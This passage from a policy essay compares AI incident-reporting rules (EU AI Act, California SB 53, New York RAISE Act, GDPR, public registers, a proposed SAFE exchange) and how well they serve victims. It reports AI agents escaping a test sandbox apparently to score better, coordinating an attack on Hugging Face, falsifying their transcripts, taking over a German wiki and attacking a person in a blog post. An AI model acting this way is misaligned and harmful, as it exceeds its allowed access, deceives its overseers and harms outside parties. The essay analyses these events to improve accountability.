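| AI Incident Database | Any alleged harm or near miss | None | Editors, then the public | No |

Article 73 mainly binds the provider, usually the developer. The provider must report a serious incident once it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. A business that uses the system and discovers a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and the authorities. The first report can be incomplete. The provider can't change the system in a way that might hide the cause until it has informed the authorities. This protects evidence a victim could need later.

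The Act's definition covers incidents that a system leads to "directly or indirectly", as the European Commission (2025) notes in its draft guidelines. But Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the main duties for those systems don't start until December 2027. An agent that books flights is probably not high-risk, so the scheme wouldn't cover the colleague's case even then.

The draft guidelines also assume that a single system caused each incident, according to *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026). In Germany's fuel market, prices rose when pricing algorithms reacted to one another, although no company had arranged it. Similarly, the travel company's agent and an airline's agent could each do something reasonable and together cancel the wrong seat. Fernández Ashman and colleagues also found no structured route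 for reports from users, researchers or civil society. A harmed person can complain to the same authority under Article 85, but it doesn't have to give them a decision.

**SB 53** requires California's Office of Emergency Services to provide a way for anyone to report a critical safety incident. A report includes the incident's date, a short description and the reasons it qualifies. The office doesn't have to reply. Reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a victim can't use that law to get the developer's report. From 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary without names.

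The route also covers only a narrow range of harms. The colleague lost no more than a seat and some money, and Scott Shambaugh suffered no physical injury when an agent attacked him in a blog post, so neither could report a qualifying incident. According to the San Francisco Public Press, lawmakers weakened a provision on hacking so that companies have to report hacking only if it causes physical harm.

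**New York's RAISE Act** would originally have required reports even when there was only a potential for serious harm, but amendments agreed with the governor brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its 72-hour deadline gives the state an earlier warning than California's does, but nobody has to tell the victims.

Data protection law is a better model on this point. Under the GDPR, an organisation that has a personal data breach must normally tell the authority within 72 hours, and must also tell the people affected if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. An agent that emails customers' medical records to a stranger could trigger both duties. A law on AI incidents could copy the duty to tell the people affected, and require the operator to give them a description of the event, a reference number and an address for complaints.

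### Public registers

Shambaugh could at least get his case into a public register. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors choose which to publish. The AIAAIC repository works similarly, while the OECD's monitor collects news reports automatically.

Later victims can search the database for similar incidents and use them to show that a developer should have known about a fault. However, most of the database's top contributors come from civil society, and Wei and Heim point out that such registers often lack the information needed to learn from an incident. An outsider can describe the cancelled seat but not the instruction that led to it. Publishing an entry can also harm the victim. An entry about Shambaugh's case that linked to the agent's post would bring more readers to the accusations, so victims should be able to ask the editors to leave out names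 and links.

Having to report an incident to several places puts extra work on the person reporting it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes how someone who finds a flaw in several companies' models has to file the same report with each of them. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center instead acts as a single contact point, taking reports of everything from chemical spills to railway accidents and passing each one to the right agency. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a hub for AI incidents whose forms would accept a lot of information but require very little. Outsiders harmed by an agent need such a form because they often know little about the incident beyond what they lost.

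### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a week-old group of technology companies and other organisations, published a draft for an industry exchange called SAFE. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes SAFE as a confidential way to learn from security incidents and near misses, without a focus on blame or enforcement. Contributors from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat wrote the first version.

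Members would report when an AI system gets into someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would also report some near misses and keep the agent's records. It would be no excuse that the agent believed it was in a simulation. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* sets out most of the timetable, and Cybersecurity Dive adds the deadline for customers:

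1. Notify the affected organisations as soon as possible.
2. Tell customers within 72 hours if there is a credible chance that their data was exposed.
3. Send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
4. Publish a preliminary factual account within 30 days, if security, legal and investigative constraints allow.
5. Provide an update on the repairs within 90 days.

SAFE does more for victims than the laws in the table because it puts notifying them first. But it protects organisations and their customers, and Shambaugh was neither. The colleague is a customer of the airline, but he lost a seat rather than data. Because the draft covers security incidents, an agent that used a valid login to make a harmful booking might not trigger a report.

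Membership is voluntary. The alliance had more than 120 members when it published the draft, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined. In September, OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, along with six more incidents, according to Wheatley's *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (2026). A company can change its own framework whenever it likes, and a victim can't enforce it.

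### Who learned of the Hugging Face break-in, and when

The draft came out after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which is a good case to check it against. OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment, apparently to do better on the test. About 1,200 of them had found a shared message board, and roughly 700 joined the attack.

The break-in happened on the weekend of 11 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Hugging Face told the public on 16 July. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that same day, unaware that its own models had carried out the attack, and began to investigate the escape on 19 July. The next day, OpenAI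 asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details, heard that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that the two companies were dealing with the same incident.

OpenAI named its models publicly on 21 July. A week later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had also used accounts on four other services during the incident, and said it would continue to notify the services' owners.

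Suppose SAFE had existed and its deadlines had started on 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection.

| SAFE step | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the affected organisation | As soon as possible | The two companies worked it out together on 20 July |
| Tell exposed customers | 23 July | On 21 July Hugging Face was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data |
| Confidential report | 24 July | There was no exchange to report to |
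| Preliminary public account | 19 August | OpenAI published a first account on 21 July and a technical report on 26 August |
| Update on repairs | 18 October | OpenAI listed its first measures on 21 July |

OpenAI would have met most of these deadlines, yet Hugging Face waited about ten days to learn who had attacked it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Deadlines that start when a company understands what happened reward slow detection. OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local. If the duty to warn others began with a reasonable suspicion, operators would sometimes raise false alarms, but a company that received one would lose only a few hours checking its systems.

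In another case from 2026, OpenAI agents occupied a dormant German wiki for two months and left about 18,000 posts, mostly unnoticed until outside researchers found them. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the European Commission confirmed receiving a report but wouldn't say when OpenAI had sent it. Outsiders sometimes detect an incident before the operator does, which is a good reason to let them file reports.

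### The limits of the law and of the outside inquiry

State officials say California's reporting duty did not apply to the Hugging Face break-in. One told legislators on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, because it caused no injury or catastrophe. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

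That exclusion may be narrower than it sounds. It is part of the deception trigger and covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI's test measured hacking. After the official spoke, METR published its finding that some of the agents had falsified their transcripts. Even so, the deception would have to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe to meet the trigger, and small falsifications might not.

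It is also unclear whether EU law required OpenAI to report the incident. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. But Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points out that the AI Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market, and OpenAI says the more capable model involved was a research prototype it never meant to release. OpenAI did not describe the other model it named, GPT-5.6 Sol, as a prototype, so the exemption may not cover the whole incident.

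OpenAI had no duty to publish anything, so the public depended on what it chose to disclose. Within days, AI executives were calling for more detail (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI published its technical report on the attack on Hugging Face on 26 August, together with reports by two independent research firms, METR and Redwood Research (Forlini, 2026). The firms examined how the agents had behaved. OpenAI limited their review to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine whether its safeguards had been effective or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

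A victim would most want these questions answered, because a negligence claim depends on whether OpenAI was careless. METR's inquiry could explain the agents' behaviour and still be of limited use to Hugging Face in court. Mission Local reports that California's attorney general announced a separate investigation, which may uncover evidence that the voluntary inquiry didn't examine. But its findings wouldn't automatically lead to compensation for Hugging Face or its users.

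### Confidential learning against victims' claims

SAFE's supporters took their model from aviation. Since 1975, pilots and other aviation workers have sent more than two million reports of mistakes and hazards to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system and removes the senders' names. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates the industry, generally can't use the reports to punish the people who sent them.

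The argument for this protection is that people report less without it. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. SAFE offers no such protection. TinyFish, a software company, quotes a passage from the draft stating that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and warns that a victim's lawyer could demand the records a company kept for SAFE. A company that expects this may report less or keep fewer records. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" from companies, but they have not yet handed over any embarrassing information.

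Copying aviation's incident reporting system might not work for AI. The US railway regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, and only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. AI developers compete fiercely and already guard details of their models, so they may be just as reluctant to take part.

Supporters of more open reporting reply that confidentiality protects the companies that caused the harm. Wei and Heim note that manufacturers have used secret settlements and court orders to keep product defects from the public. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes an independent investigation agency and a way for the public to report incidents. GovAI also calls for independent investigations,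 and would make developers report near misses and incidents during training and testing. But it recommends trying out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

Aviation is more open than the comparison with SAFE suggests. Its confidential reporting system is mainly for hazards and near misses, and doesn't protect reports of accidents or crimes. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and publishes its findings. People claiming damages can use the factual findings in court, though not the board's conclusions about the cause. A passenger injured in a crash therefore doesn't need anyone's confidential report.

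The same division could work for agents. Suppose the travel company tells SAFE in confidence that it had known since March that its agent cancelled whole bookings. A court could withhold that report from the colleague but still order the company to give him the emails from March and the action record. He would then be no worse off than if the company had never reported, and the company couldn't hide a document by attaching it to a report. Any protection should also cover only fines, not his claim for compensation, and apply only if the company has told him about the cancellation.

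This still favours people with lawyers, since the colleague can't ask for emails he doesn't know about. The notice he receives should therefore give the basic facts, including when the company first learned of the fault. A company that has cancelled a stranger's seat has a weak claim to keep that date from him, though companies will object that it is the most damaging part of their report. If having to tell him stops the company from reporting voluntarily, the report should be mandatory.
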